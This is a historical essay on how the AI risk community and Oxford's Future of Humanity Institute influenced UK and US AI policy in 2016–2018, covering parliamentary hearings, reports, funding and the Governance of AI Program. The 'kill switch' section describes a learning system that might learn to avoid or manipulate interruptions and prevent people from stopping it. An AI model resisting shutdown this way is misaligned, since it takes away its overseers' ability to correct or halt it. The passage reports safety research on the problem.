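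Working on today's problems plausibly prepares us for tomorrow's, up to a point. Methods for stopping a cleaning robot from cheating may help with more capable systems, and researchers can test them cheaply. But Critch's objection to trial and error still applies to those later systems. The committee's phrase about managing longer-term challenges leaves room for work on them, the part of the policy that someone who dismissed the fears would have the least reason to fund.

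The committee's conclusion was roughly right for 2016 but too confident as a general rule. Few respondents proposed a policy that only someone who believed in AI risk would want, and general AI seemed far away. The conclusion would stop holding as general AI came closer, so the milestones mattered. Unfortunately, the drafters did not say what should happen when one was reached.

The administration then focused on jobs. On 20 December 2016 it published its third report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, with contributions from the Council of Economic Advisers and four other White House offices. The White House still expected machines to outperform people at more and more tasks, but the danger it described was that workers would lose out. It called for "aggressive policy action" to help them, which was more forceful than anything it had proposed about losing control of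 AI.

When the Princeton interviewer asked Felten what the reports concluded, he said that AI was "up there with the internet and mobile computing". He hoped to do more work on the fairness of automated decisions and on jobs. He did not mention superintelligence, which he had listed among the reasons for starting.

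## Who was heard and quoted in the UK parliamentary inquiries

Nicola Blackwood, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, opened its first hearing on robotics and AI on 24 May 2016 by saying that people held very different views of the future. She said Elon Musk had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", while others thought general AI was still decades away. She then asked Nick Jennings, who represented the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, where AI really stood.

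The two views are compatible, because a machine can be both decades away and dangerous. But the contrast made the question sound like one about timing, and Jennings answered it that way. He said narrow AI was already in everyday use, for example in smartphone voice recognition, while general AI, as people knew it from films, was "an extremely long way away".

In its terms of reference, the committee had asked for evidence on jobs, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. It had not asked about safety and control by name, as the White House would a month later. General AI seems to have come up in the first question because Blackwood, the chair, remembered what Musk had said about it at MIT. This is the best British evidence that fame prompted officials to ask about general AI.

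### The "Terminator" question

The four witnesses on the first panel came from organizations that governments routinely consult about science. Besides Jennings, the MPs heard Philip Nelson, who chaired Research Councils UK, the public research funders, and Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics center for the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College London spoke for the AAAI, which also wrote to the White House that year. The AAAI and the UK Computing Research Committee had jointly sent the MPs written evidence, which they said Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds coordinated after consulting a representative selection of AAAI members.

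These witnesses mostly wanted to talk about investment and skills, but the MPs kept returning to loss of control. Jim Dowd asked whether the public feared we were creating something "we may not be able to control". Graham Stringer apologized in advance for asking "the 'Terminator' question" of whether AI might get out of control, even in the middle distance, and if not, why not. Dowd then brought up a *Star Trek* film and asked whether engineers could build in something like Asimov's laws of robotics. Chris Green later mentioned *Demolition Man*, and Blackwood ended with *Captain America: Civil War*.

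Four of the eight MPs present raised loss of control in some form, but none of them mentioned Bostrom or his book. The films also weaken the case that fame prompted these questions a little, since Stringer could have asked his at any time after *The Terminator* came out in 1984. Musk may still have made it easier to raise in a parliamentary committee.

Buckingham told Stringer that anything of the kind was "an awfully long way away". He thought that going too far "down the sci-fi route" would distract people from jobs and growth. Jennings said that it would not trouble anyone in the room in their lifetime, because nobody knew how to get there from current systems. Stringer pointed out that it might still happen later. Nelson replied that the future was notoriously hard to predict, and Stringer said, "But you're not ruling it out." Nelson answered that if people used the technology well and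 regulated it properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away".

This was the weakest of the answers, because regulators cannot prevent a danger by inspecting systems that nobody knows how to inspect. A few minutes earlier, Dowd had asked how anyone could check a system that keeps learning after its release. Jennings had admitted that scientists did not really know how to do this in general, and Nelson had agreed that it was a fundamental problem. Nelson could have said that there was plenty of time to solve it, but then his confidence would have depended on the estimate of timing, which the next panel was about to dispute.

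### An Oxford research fellow

Owen Cotton-Barratt sat on the second panel beside Richard Moyes of Article 36, an organization that campaigns about weapons. The official record lists Cotton-Barratt as a research fellow at FHI. The written evidence supporting him came from FHI, the Cambridge center, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. He was the only one of the committee's 12 witnesses from the AI risk community, which had none of the 17 speakers at the White House's public workshop on safety.

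It is hard to say whether the committee invited him because of his ties to the community or his Oxford affiliation. Researchers in the network organized the joint submission, without which the MPs might never have noticed him. But the committee did not invite the American charity or the Global Priorities Project to speak, although both had signed the submission. It chose someone with a doctorate and an academic post. Blackwood was also the MP for Oxford West and Abingdon, so she may have known about FHI as a local institution, though there is no record that she did.

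She first asked the new panel what she had asked Jennings. Cotton-Barratt said it was extremely hard to be confident. He said that in several surveys, the average AI expert gave an even chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of it in the 2020s. He warned that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but said they knew the technology better than outsiders and that MPs should take their judgment seriously.

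Blackwood immediately repeated the 10% figure to Moyes, then cited the article by Hawking "and other scientists" saying that AI might be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. She asked whether such a polarized position helped the debate. Moyes said that he had no idea about the future of general AI, which was not his field. Cotton-Barratt later returned to the question and defended Hawking. He said that the outcome could also lie "somewhere in the middle", but that a technology that might transform society deserved attention even if it was decades away.

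In this exchange, the MPs heard a figure from an AI risk community survey and a celebrity's warning within a minute of each other. Hearing both gave the chair a reason to treat the warning as more than a film plot and showed her why the figure mattered.

Jennings was wrong if the surveyed experts were right, since a 45-year-old MP in the room would be 69 in 2040 and 79 in 2050. The committee did not ask either man to respond to the other. Blackwood put much the same question to witnesses at the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's second hearing, on 28 June. Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, called general AI "a very distant prospect". He argued that recent progress came less from fundamental advances in algorithms than from finding narrow tasks, with plenty of data, where existing methods could be applied.

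Osborne was also at Oxford, and unlike Cotton-Barratt he worked directly on machine learning. Both were heard because of their academic standing, but it did not help the MPs choose between their quite different estimates. Osborne gave a reason for his view, but he was one researcher, while Cotton-Barratt could only report surveys of what many researchers had guessed.

### What he asked Parliament to do

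When Blackwood asked what legislators should be thinking about now, Cotton-Barratt said it was too early for a definitive answer to many of the long-term questions, and "as legislators you should not be trying to create one". But he wanted the rules they wrote for current technology to remain sound if AI became far more capable. He said there was "a bit of stickiness in the way things are set up", so a rule designed only for current systems might stay in force when it no longer made sense. The Future of Humanity Institute summarized this as advice not to assume that AI has a clear upper limit.

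He also acknowledged that research on the problem might seem premature. It is normally best to wait, because studying how to control a technology is easier once people have built some of it. He made an exception for AI because its effects might be so extreme that it was worth trying to "design ahead". This argument is better than the one from surveys because it works even for someone who thinks general AI is unlikely this century, provided they think the stakes are high enough. Its weakness is that early research may be useless if the eventual machines work differently from what researchers expected, and he did not say how likely that was.

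Green asked Cotton-Barratt how to arrange "a value alignment" between AI systems and our moral codes. Value alignment was a technical term among researchers worried about misstated goals, and few MPs would have come across it by chance. Green or the committee's staff probably took it from a written submission, though that is a guess. If so, the AI risk community influenced the wording of a question as well as the answers. Cotton-Barratt replied that powerful systems might take actions with large effects that nobody could fully understand or monitor, so it was important that those actions served our interests. Researchers were still writing agendas for studying this.

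At the end he told the MPs that aligning machines with human interests might turn out to be easy or hard, and that reasonable people held both views. He did not think this disagreement justified assuming it would be easy. He asked the government to support academic research on the question, which would have benefited his own institute, or to study it internally. He did not mention extinction, although the institute existed largely to study it.

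### What the MPs used

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its report on 12 October 2016. Cotton-Barratt appears in six of its 99 numbered paragraphs, in one of them only in a footnote. Of the 12 witnesses, only Dave Coplin of Microsoft appears in more, with eight. The MPs also cited the joint submission, a separate submission from the Global Priorities Project, and one from Huw Price, a founder of the Cambridge center. The community was well represented in these citations, given that it had sent only a handful of the 67 submissions.

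| Paragraph | What the MPs used | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | General AI does not exist yet | Price, in a footnote |
| 16 | New jobs we cannot imagine might replace those lost to automation | Global Priorities Project |
| 43 | Nobody really knows how AlphaGo beat the best human player | Cotton-Barratt's testimony, with a footnote to the Global Priorities Project |
| 45 | AI systems should be able to show how they reach decisions | Cotton-Barratt's testimony |
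| 51 | AI could improve healthcare but leave patients with less privacy | Cotton-Barratt's testimony |
| 59 | Ethical and legal questions deserve attention now | Cotton-Barratt's testimony, in a footnote |
| 65 | Britain leads the world in studying these questions and could use a "Warnock-style" commission | Cotton-Barratt's testimony and the joint submission |
| 66 | Who should help to set the rules | Cotton-Barratt's later written evidence |

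The MPs used the community's evidence, but mostly on subjects other than the one the community existed to raise. Most of the passages that draw on it are about systems that already existed in 2016. Paragraph 16, for example, uses a reassuring remark about employment from the Global Priorities Project, which studied threats to human survival.

The healthcare passage is an odd one to quote. It came from a question by Matt Warman about Google's access to patient records at the Royal Free, a London hospital. Cotton-Barratt had said he was not sure any AI was involved and did not know the details. The MPs learned on a visit to DeepMind that the app in question did not use AI. They still quoted his general remarks, including the useful point that AI lets people get more information from the same shared data.

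His support for transparency, quoted in paragraph 45, also came out under pressure. Stringer had pointed out that patients could not give a machine permission for its decisions because they could not interact with it. He asked whether a lack of transparency would limit the practical uses of such machines, and Cotton-Barratt said, "It could." Stringer replied, "That is a political answer." Cotton-Barratt then argued for "a push towards developing meaningful transparency", which the MPs quoted. This point bears on AI risk because a system that people can understand is easier to correct, but the MPs used it to discuss doctors and patients.

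The MPs changed the direction of his argument in two places. He had said that human-level AI deserved attention even though it might be decades away, because so much was at stake. In paragraph 59, the MPs cited this answer in arguing for attention to current systems. They wrote that some of the more transformational effects might be decades away, but that driverless cars and computers that help with cancer had already arrived, so the ethical and legal questions deserved attention now.

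Something similar happened in paragraph 65. Cotton-Barratt had described "a small but growing research community looking into these questions", meaning how to get good rather than bad outcomes from very powerful AI. The MPs applied his description to the governance of robotics and AI in general. In the conclusions, this became the claim that Britain was "world-leading when it comes to considering the implications of AI". The summary at the front, which many readers would not have read past, also includes this claim.

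The MPs may have accepted this claim a little too easily. Cotton-Barratt worked at one of the institutes he praised, and the MPs supported his statement with a footnote to the joint evidence from the AAAI and the UK Computing Research Committee. Still, the claim was reasonable in 2016 for academic work on the long-term question, though much less obviously true of work on bias, privacy or legal liability, which many universities elsewhere also studied.

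They treated other witnesses in the same way. Moyes had complained that people sometimes presented weapons technology to him as if it were on "a relentless track" that nobody could alter. The MPs quoted him in their introduction to explain why policymakers should examine new technologies early. Select committees often do this, and it is not necessarily unfair, but it means that a count of citations exaggerates a witness's influence, since a committee can quote someone without taking up their point.

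### Three sentences on general AI

The committee directly addressed AI risk in only three sentences, in its report's opening chapter. The MPs wrote that general AI did not exist yet, and that people still debated when it might arrive and whether it was possible. They then quoted Hawking "and others", who thought that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "potentially our worst mistake ever". In the next paragraph the MPs discussed the difference between robots and AI.

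The MPs did not explain what the mistake would be. A reader unfamiliar with misstated goals or resistance to correction would learn only that a famous physicist was worried. The MPs named Russell, the article's one AI researcher, only in the footnote. The drafters in Washington had at least described the fear, including the possibility of human extinction, and explained why they were not basing policy on it, whereas the MPs neither accepted the fear nor argued against it.

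In the surrounding paragraphs, the MPs quoted whatever was useful, with little regard for the author's background. To illustrate how narrow current systems were, they quoted Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, who had called what machines could do "specialised tricks" in a lecture at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They took a working definition of AI from a group called Transpolitica. Karran wrote its submission, *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, and thanked members of the Transhumanist Party UK for commenting on his drafts. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, are an unusual source for a parliamentary committee. But Karran had deliberately covered only narrow AI, because companies were already starting to deploy it, and his definition fitted what the MPs wanted to write about.

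Bostrom does not appear in the discussion. The closest the MPs came to mentioning him was a footnote citing an *Economist* article headed "Frankenstein's paperclips", presumably an allusion to his best-known example. They cited it for its report that Google's photo app had labeled images of black people as gorillas.

The MPs' report also left out the survey dates, and gave no other estimate of when general AI might arrive. Blackwood had picked up on the dates in the hearing, and the White House report published the same day included survey dates in a discussion of how to monitor progress. The MPs did print an estimate by Osborne and his colleague Carl Benedikt Frey that 35% of British jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. Both estimates were uncertain, and both came to the MPs through Oxford researchers. The Oxford Martin School (2016), to which Osborne and FHI both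 belonged, reported the two contributions side by side. Academic standing alone might have led the MPs to print both. The main reason they printed only the jobs estimate is probably that jobs were in the committee's terms of reference and general AI was not.

Changes in the committee may also have contributed. Blackwood left the chair in July. Of the four MPs who had raised loss of control, only Green attended the meeting on 13 September where the committee agreed the report. The absent members could still have commented on drafts, so their absence may not have mattered much.

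### The kill switch and the visit to DeepMind

Under the heading "Safety and Control", the MPs described work by DeepMind and academics at the University of Oxford on a "kill switch", code to let people interrupt an AI system repeatedly without the system learning how to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. A system that learns from rewards might otherwise discover that it receives less reward when somebody stops it, and start to prevent people from doing so. The White House drafters had not covered this problem.

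The Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that the kill switch in this passage was the subject of a paper by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and the institute's researcher Stuart Armstrong. The MPs named neither man and cited BBC News. So the community's most direct contribution on AI risk reached Parliament's report through a company's publicity, and readers could not tell that an institute devoted to studying human extinction was involved.

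The MPs then gave one sentence to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper with the cleaning robot example, and did not list the problems it describes. The White House had discussed the paper at much greater length.

They may have learned some of this from DeepMind. On 6 June 2016, two days before the BBC's story, Blackwood, Warman and Victoria Borwick visited the company's offices in King's Cross and questioned two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis. According to the committee's note of the visit, they discussed AlphaGo, healthcare, ethics and safety; the note does not mention general AI. The founders said that safety was incredibly important and that developers should keep AI "within defined constraints" while it explored.

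None of the three explanations fully covers this route. DeepMind's founders had signed the 2015 open letter on AI research, and the company worked with FHI, so the community played some part. But the three select committee members went to King's Cross to hear from DeepMind because it had built AlphaGo and belonged to Google, whatever its views on the long term.

### Who proposed the commission?

The committee concluded that it was too soon to regulate the whole field but that careful scrutiny should begin at once. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would set out principles for developing and using AI and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression".

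FHI said the MPs drew on Cotton-Barratt's testimony in making this recommendation, but this overstates his role in the text. The MPs used his testimony to argue that Britain had the expertise, and took the idea of a "Warnock-style" commission from the joint written submission. The name refers to Baroness Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s, which led to a permanent authority on human fertilization. The comparison was a clever one to offer politicians because it reminded them of a time when Parliament had handled a frightening new technology well.

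The organization Future Advocacy also proposed a commission modelled on Warnock's. Geoff Mulgan, the head of the innovation charity Nesta, had called for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February 2016, before the inquiry opened. Jennings, the witness most dismissive of general AI, had told the MPs that Warnock's commission was "a good model". He contrasted it with the handling of genetically modified crops, where he thought the authorities had consulted the public too late.

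This makes it impossible to credit the commission to any one of them. The AI risk community helped put forward an idea that people with quite different concerns also liked, which probably made it easier for the MPs to recommend. The community seems to have had more influence on the details. After the hearing, Cotton-Barratt wrote to suggest a group of AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, and representatives of industry and ministries. The MPs asked for a similar mixture, but added lawyers, natural scientists, campaigning organizations and the public, and left out the ministries.

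According to the Oxford Martin School, FHI had also proposed that industry and government create regulatory bodies to ensure the safe development of AI. This went well beyond MIRI's advice to the White House to avoid broad regulation, so the community was not pushing a single policy. The MPs preferred to wait. Buckingham had warned them against "too much red tape", and the trade association techUK had told them that early rules might stifle innovation. They quoted both at length. Cotton-Barratt also favoured waiting, but because nobody yet knew the answers, so the MPs did not have to choose between his reason and theirs.

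It is uncertain whether the commission would have dealt with AI risk. Its remit included "potential developments" as well as recent ones, and "limits to its progression" could hardly refer only to narrow applications, so a chair who took general AI seriously could have studied it. But just before the recommendation, the MPs listed the issues that needed attention as verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety. Under a more sceptical chair, the commission could have fulfilled its remit by working on those issues without studying general AI.

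### The House of Lords

The House of Lords appointed its own Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017. Its remit, printed at the front of its report *AI in the UK* (2018), was to consider "the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in artificial intelligence". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired it. The members included the sociologist Anthony Giddens, the film producer David Puttnam, the broadcaster Joan Bakewell, the science writer Matt Ridley and the Bishop of Oxford. People with such varied careers were likely to ask broad questions about society, and the remit covered such questions.

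Neither committee's published remit required or ruled out questions about safety, control or general AI. These subjects came up in the Commons because the chair and three colleagues chose to ask about them, so transcripts are a better guide than remits to what concerns politicians.

The Lords published their report on 16 April 2018. The law firm Bird & Bird summarized the 181-page document for clients in *Artificial intelligence in the UK*, noting the peers' strong emphasis on ethics and their warning that a few technology giants might monopolize AI. The firm also listed proposals to give people more control over their personal data, make AI more transparent, teach it in schools and use it in the National Health Service. The peers saw no need for a new AI regulator. In *AI in the UK*, another law firm, CMS, highlighted the report's five-point ethical framework for developing and applying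 AI.

Monopoly is the main topic added to those the MPs had covered. A company's control over data and markets is a different problem from a machine escaping human control, so concern about monopoly does not count as concern about losing control of AI.

An ethical framework also covers only part of what Cotton-Barratt had asked the MPs to think about. Choosing good principles settles what people want from AI, but not how to make a very capable system act on them. Green had raised that question, and Cotton-Barratt had said researchers were only beginning to study it. The principles may be enough for a company deciding whether to buy a particular product, because it can reject a system that breaks them. This is less reliable if the system is too complicated for anyone to tell whether it follows them.

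The peers had a practical reason to emphasize ethics. *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee*, Parliament's press notice for the report, promised a major economic boost and described putting ethics at the center of AI as the best way to achieve it. Lord Clement-Jones said that Britain could "lead the international community in AI's ethical development" instead of passively accepting the consequences. This gave even ministers mainly interested in growth a reason to care about ethics.

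The Lords' theme also resembles what the MPs had written 18 months earlier, when they said that Britain was well placed to provide "global intellectual leadership" on the implications of AI. The MPs had supported that claim with Cotton-Barratt's remark that Britain had "the intellectual leadership" on the long-term future of AI. But the peers could easily have thought of the theme without reading his evidence, because British politicians often say that their country can lead the world in something.

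## Whether Oxford's governance program was an academic or a community channel

Owen Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to MPs in 2016 as a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), after groups from the AI risk community had made the institute's case in writing. By the time the Lords committee reported in April 2018, FHI had a program for such work, the Governance of AI Program. Its staff held Oxford posts, and much of its money came from a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Officials who listened to them may have been hearing from Oxford, from the AI risk community, or from both without knowing it.

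### How a three-year project came to AI

The fullest history of FHI is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, a longtime researcher there, wrote it as the institute closed and warned that it was neither unbiased nor complete.

Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years, with money from the entrepreneur James Martin. At first the institute worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. It had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognize, sometimes on less relevant subjects to bring in money. FHI turned to AI almost by accident, after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011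 and 2012.

Part of the AI risk community also started at FHI. In November 2006 the institute helped to launch a group blog, Overcoming Bias, from which the rationalist forum LessWrong later grew. In Oxford, the FHI researcher Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill brought together the ideas behind effective altruism. The movement was therefore still forming when it became tied to the university.

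### Who paid

The first three rows of the table come from Sandberg. The others come from the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*.

| When | Who paid | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million | Starting and running FHI |
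| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | Systemic risk in insurance |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.5 million | AI policy center with Cambridge |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | General support |
| July 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Up to £13.4 million over three years | AI, biosecurity, other long-term research, and training |

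Sandberg calculated that the Martin School, part of the university, provided 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016, the insurer Amlin 20%, and private donors the rest. He seems to have left out the Future of Life Institute's award, which would have changed the shares. Even so, the school and Amlin had provided most of FHI's funding in the decade before it wrote to the White House and Parliament. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy still described most of FHI's funding as academic grants.

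The balance then changed quickly. FHI had been spending about £1 million a year, and the 2018 award was worth up to £4.5 million a year. Sandberg said the donation was the largest Oxford's philosophy faculty had received by then, but that much of it went unspent because the faculty could not, or later would not, process new hires.

FHI still had other funders. The European Research Council gave €2 million for a project on precaution under uncertainty, and the Leverhulme Trust supported FHI through the trust's new center at Cambridge. But the Governance of AI Program began just as Open Philanthropy became FHI's most important donor, so the program depended on community money far more than FHI had when Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*.

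### From a research fellow to a center

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant paid for the Strategic AI Research Centre. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Open Philanthropy had helped Musk fund the grant. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) summarizes the proposal, in which the applicants promised to "develop policies to be enacted by governments, industry leaders, and others". The people who later did the work were less ambitious, since by 2017 Carrick Flynn was arguing that it was too early to propose policies.

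The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hired Miles Brundage in 2016 as its policy research fellow. That year Flynn and Allan Dafoe, an assistant professor of political science at Yale, set up the Global Politics of AI Research Group. According to FHI's *Annual Review 2016*, the group had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. FHI also said it was recruiting a leading international relations specialist from a top American university. This was presumably Dafoe, who came to Oxford in 2017 to start the Governance of AI Program.

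Open Philanthropy gave Yale $299,320 for Dafoe's work, including two research assistants and the cost of his stay in Oxford. It then gave Oxford £323,646 so that he could continue at FHI. In 2018 the program became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. In its report for that year, GovAI counted five full-time researchers and the equivalent of one and a half project managers. Many people wrote about it as if it were much larger, partly because researchers at other universities were affiliated with it.

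The early staff show how hard it is to sort people into academics and community members.

| Person | Training | Earlier post | Route into the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Political science | Assistant professor at Yale | Led the research group at Yale, then moved to FHI in 2017 |
| Carrick Flynn | Law degree from Yale | Public interest organizations in several countries | Came to FHI to do office work and became a research project manager in 2016 |
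| Ben Garfinkel | Degree from Yale in physics, and in mathematics and philosophy | Student | Founding member of the Yale group, later a doctoral student at Oxford |

Flynn counts as community-trained, but Dafoe does not, because he had an academic career before he joined FHI. Garfinkel, whose degrees are listed on GovAI's page *Ben Garfinkel*, could count either way. He joined a professor's research group at the university where he earned his degree, as many future academics do. But an FHI employee had helped to found the group, and dozens of volunteers worked with it, as they might for a political movement. All three men also had links to Yale, which may explain how they met as much as a shared concern about AI does.

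None of them came from government. FHI could recruit people with that kind of background. In 2016 it hired Piers Millett, who had been acting head of the unit that supports the UN Biological Weapons Convention, to work on biotechnology. AI risk had no treaty or officials to administer one, so there was nobody like Millett to hire. In 2017, Open Philanthropy listed FHI's relatively little experience of policy analysis and advocacy among its reservations.

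### What the program wrote

Dafoe drafted the research agenda *AI Governance* in July 2017 and published it in August 2018. Dafoe (2018) called AI a "potent general purpose technology" and wrote that progress might be rapid and that experts expected superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within decades. He framed the overall problem, tried to list every question that might prove pivotal, and pointed readers to published work on each. He was writing for researchers who might enter the field, not for ministers. The agenda was close to the "disentanglement research" that Flynn had called for.

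Jeffrey Ding wrote for a wider audience. In "Deciphering China's AI Dream", also from 2018, he compared China's AI strategy with its earlier plans for science and technology. He connected China's AI policies to what AI development requires, such as computer hardware, data and talented scientists, and devised an index for estimating any country's AI potential. Sandberg credited him with correcting several widespread misconceptions about competition between the United States and China. This mattered to people worried about AI risk because exaggerating a rival's progress could encourage a race in which both sides neglect safety. Officials could use Ding's research without accepting any claims about superintelligence.

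The third major publication, "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", came out in February 2018. It grew out of a workshop held a year earlier, which its lead author, Brundage, had helped organize. Participants came from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Brundage's co-authors included Garfinkel, Shahar Avin of the Cambridge center, Helen Toner, and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who both later co-founded Anthropic. The report surveyed ways people might use AI to threaten security and recommended ways to forecast, prevent and mitigate those threats. GovAI said that FHI had largely prepared the report, so the long list of authors makes it look more like a joint effort than it was.

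Malicious use is a different problem from losing control of a machine. Sandberg wrote that FHI concentrated mainly on dangers from AI systems "with no human maliciousness". But according to GovAI, more than 50 news outlets, including the BBC and the *New York Times*, covered the malicious use report. Obama had also preferred to talk about hackers when asked about superintelligence in his *Wired* interview. The program reached a large audience most easily with threats that officials already understood.

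Its members were also open about their concern with advanced AI. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wrote a paper, published in an Oxford University Press volume, on what policy should aim for if superintelligence arrived. Dafoe, Katja Grace and others also surveyed machine learning researchers. According to Sandberg's summary, the researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave a non-trivial probability to extremely bad outcomes. Altmetric, a company that tracks online attention to research, ranked the survey as the 16th most discussed academic paper of 2017.

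### Who in government was listening

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had many government contacts before the governance program began. In its review of 2016, it listed visitors from the Singaporean prime minister's office, Japan's economy ministry, the Swedish foreign ministry and the French parliament. It said it had also consulted with the British prime minister's office, the US Department of Defense, and the research agencies DARPA and IARPA. Jason Matheny, FHI's former director of research, was running IARPA at the time, so that contact may have been due more to him than to Oxford.

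A list of visitors does not show what they asked or how they used the answers. FHI also sometimes overstated its influence. For example, its review counted "President Obama's discussion of Nick Bostrom's work" among the year's media mentions, though Obama had not named Bostrom.

The best evidence for 2018 comes from the European Parliament. Dafoe spoke at a hearing of its security and defense subcommittee, and Brundage wrote a paper for "Should we fear artificial intelligence?", an analysis by its Scientific Foresight Unit. He argued for "conditional optimism", meaning that AI could benefit humanity enormously if people first solved the technical, ethical and political problems. In Washington, Georgetown University invited Ding to lecture to people in policymaking circles because of his China report.

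This is a respectable record for five researchers, but it consists of invitations. GovAI named the newspapers that had covered its reports but no official document that had cited one. The invitations came after the White House and the Commons committee had published their reports, so the program cannot be the reason either took up AI.

### The case that it was a university unit

Defenders of the program's academic standing can point to its researchers' publications. The expert survey appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Armstrong's paper with DeepMind's Laurent Orseau on interrupting AI systems appeared at an established conference on uncertainty in AI. Reviewers at both had no reason to favor FHI and could reject a weak argument regardless of who funded it.

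Oxford also had real control over who worked at FHI. Sandberg complained that the philosophy faculty made it nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines, or anyone who lacked conventional academic credentials such as a postdoc at an elite university. This was bad for an institute that wanted lawyers and engineers, but it means that an Oxford title at FHI was not easy to get. Those who were hired then had to prove themselves on short contracts, and FHI offered extensions to only about 30% of them.

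FHI had reason to approach governments without a political movement pushing it. The Oxford Martin School, under Ian Goldin, expected its institutes to explain how their research could change the world, and it supported policy outreach to that end. Academics in other fields do similar outreach, as when a historian of medicine briefs a health minister.

The range of opinion at FHI may be the best argument for treating it as a place of scholarship, since an organization that existed only to spread alarm would have had little use for Eric Drexler or Michael Osborne. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which he published there in 2019, that in many situations there is little need for an AI agent with its own goals, because a collection of specialized AI services could provide the benefits with fewer of the risks. This seriously challenges the picture of AI behind Bostrom's paperclips.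 Sandberg named Osborne among the FHI staff who had spoken to Parliament, and Osborne had told MPs in 2016 that general AI was a very distant prospect.

Finally, foundations with strong opinions fund a great deal of university research. Cancer charities want a cure, for example, but people do not usually say that the laboratories they support are academic in name only.

### The case that it was a community project

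The argument that the program was a community channel concerns who chose the researchers and questions. Nick Beckstead, who investigated Open Philanthropy's 2017 and 2018 grants, had been a research fellow at FHI. He listed researchers with "values aligned with effective altruism" among the institute's strengths, whereas a cancer charity rarely asks whether the biologists it funds share its moral philosophy. Open Philanthropy also gave the University of Oxford $776,271 for a new office for effective altruism organizations, and in 2016 FHI recruited MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves to set up a proposed institute for effective altruism within the university.

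The program's staff addressed the community directly. Markus Anderljung announced the 2018 annual report on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the team gave six talks that year at the movement's conferences. Sandberg later said that FHI had played down credentials, mainstream acceptance and "the normal academic game". He said that in its early European project on human enhancement, the institute delivered what the funders required while protecting time for the questions its researchers really cared about.

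In a 2018 poem, Bostrom imagined FHI as a tweedy don by day and a superhero by night, and asked why it should not be based at Oxford, where "our unusual proclivities are shielded from ridicule". The joke depends on the university's respectability protecting ideas that people elsewhere might have laughed at. An anonymous member Sandberg quoted listed "legitimization" among the things FHI had provided for the wider network.

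This argument does not assume that anyone deceived officials, and Open Philanthropy published its grants and its reasons for them. The more serious worry is selection bias in funding. If a single donor pays most of the people who study a question, and prefers those who already think it important, the literature will look more unanimous than the experts are. An official who sees only "University of Oxford" on the cover cannot correct for that. Peer review does not help much, since reviewers can reject a bad paper but cannot commission a skeptical one that nobody funded.

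Drexler's book shows that FHI could support a critic, but this only partly answers the question. He disagreed about the form advanced AI would take and did not argue that the subject deserved less attention.

### Can the two be separated?

The academic and community channels can be separated at some steps and not at others. Open Philanthropy's stated reasons show that community ties mattered when it awarded the money. They also mattered when Flynn came to Oxford, since few Yale law graduates would take a temporary office job at an obscure institute unless they cared about its cause. When the European Parliament heard from Dafoe, he was an Oxford researcher and former Yale professor, and his community ties were much less visible. Ding was probably invited to Georgetown for his knowledge of China rather than for his academic position or community ties.

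Officials saw the program largely as an academic channel, while its main donor saw it largely as a community project. From about 2017, the academic channel also depended on the community, because without Open Philanthropy's money Oxford might have produced a few papers on AI policy instead of a center.

The answer is different for 2016, when Cotton-Barratt testified and FHI wrote to the White House. FHI was eleven years old by then, and most of its past funding had come from the Martin School and Amlin, so its standing at Oxford was much more than an affiliation paid for by a donor.

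### Leaving Oxford

GovAI left Oxford in 2021. If officials had valued it only for the university's name, it should have lost its audience afterward, so the departure is a rough test of whether it was an academic or a community channel.

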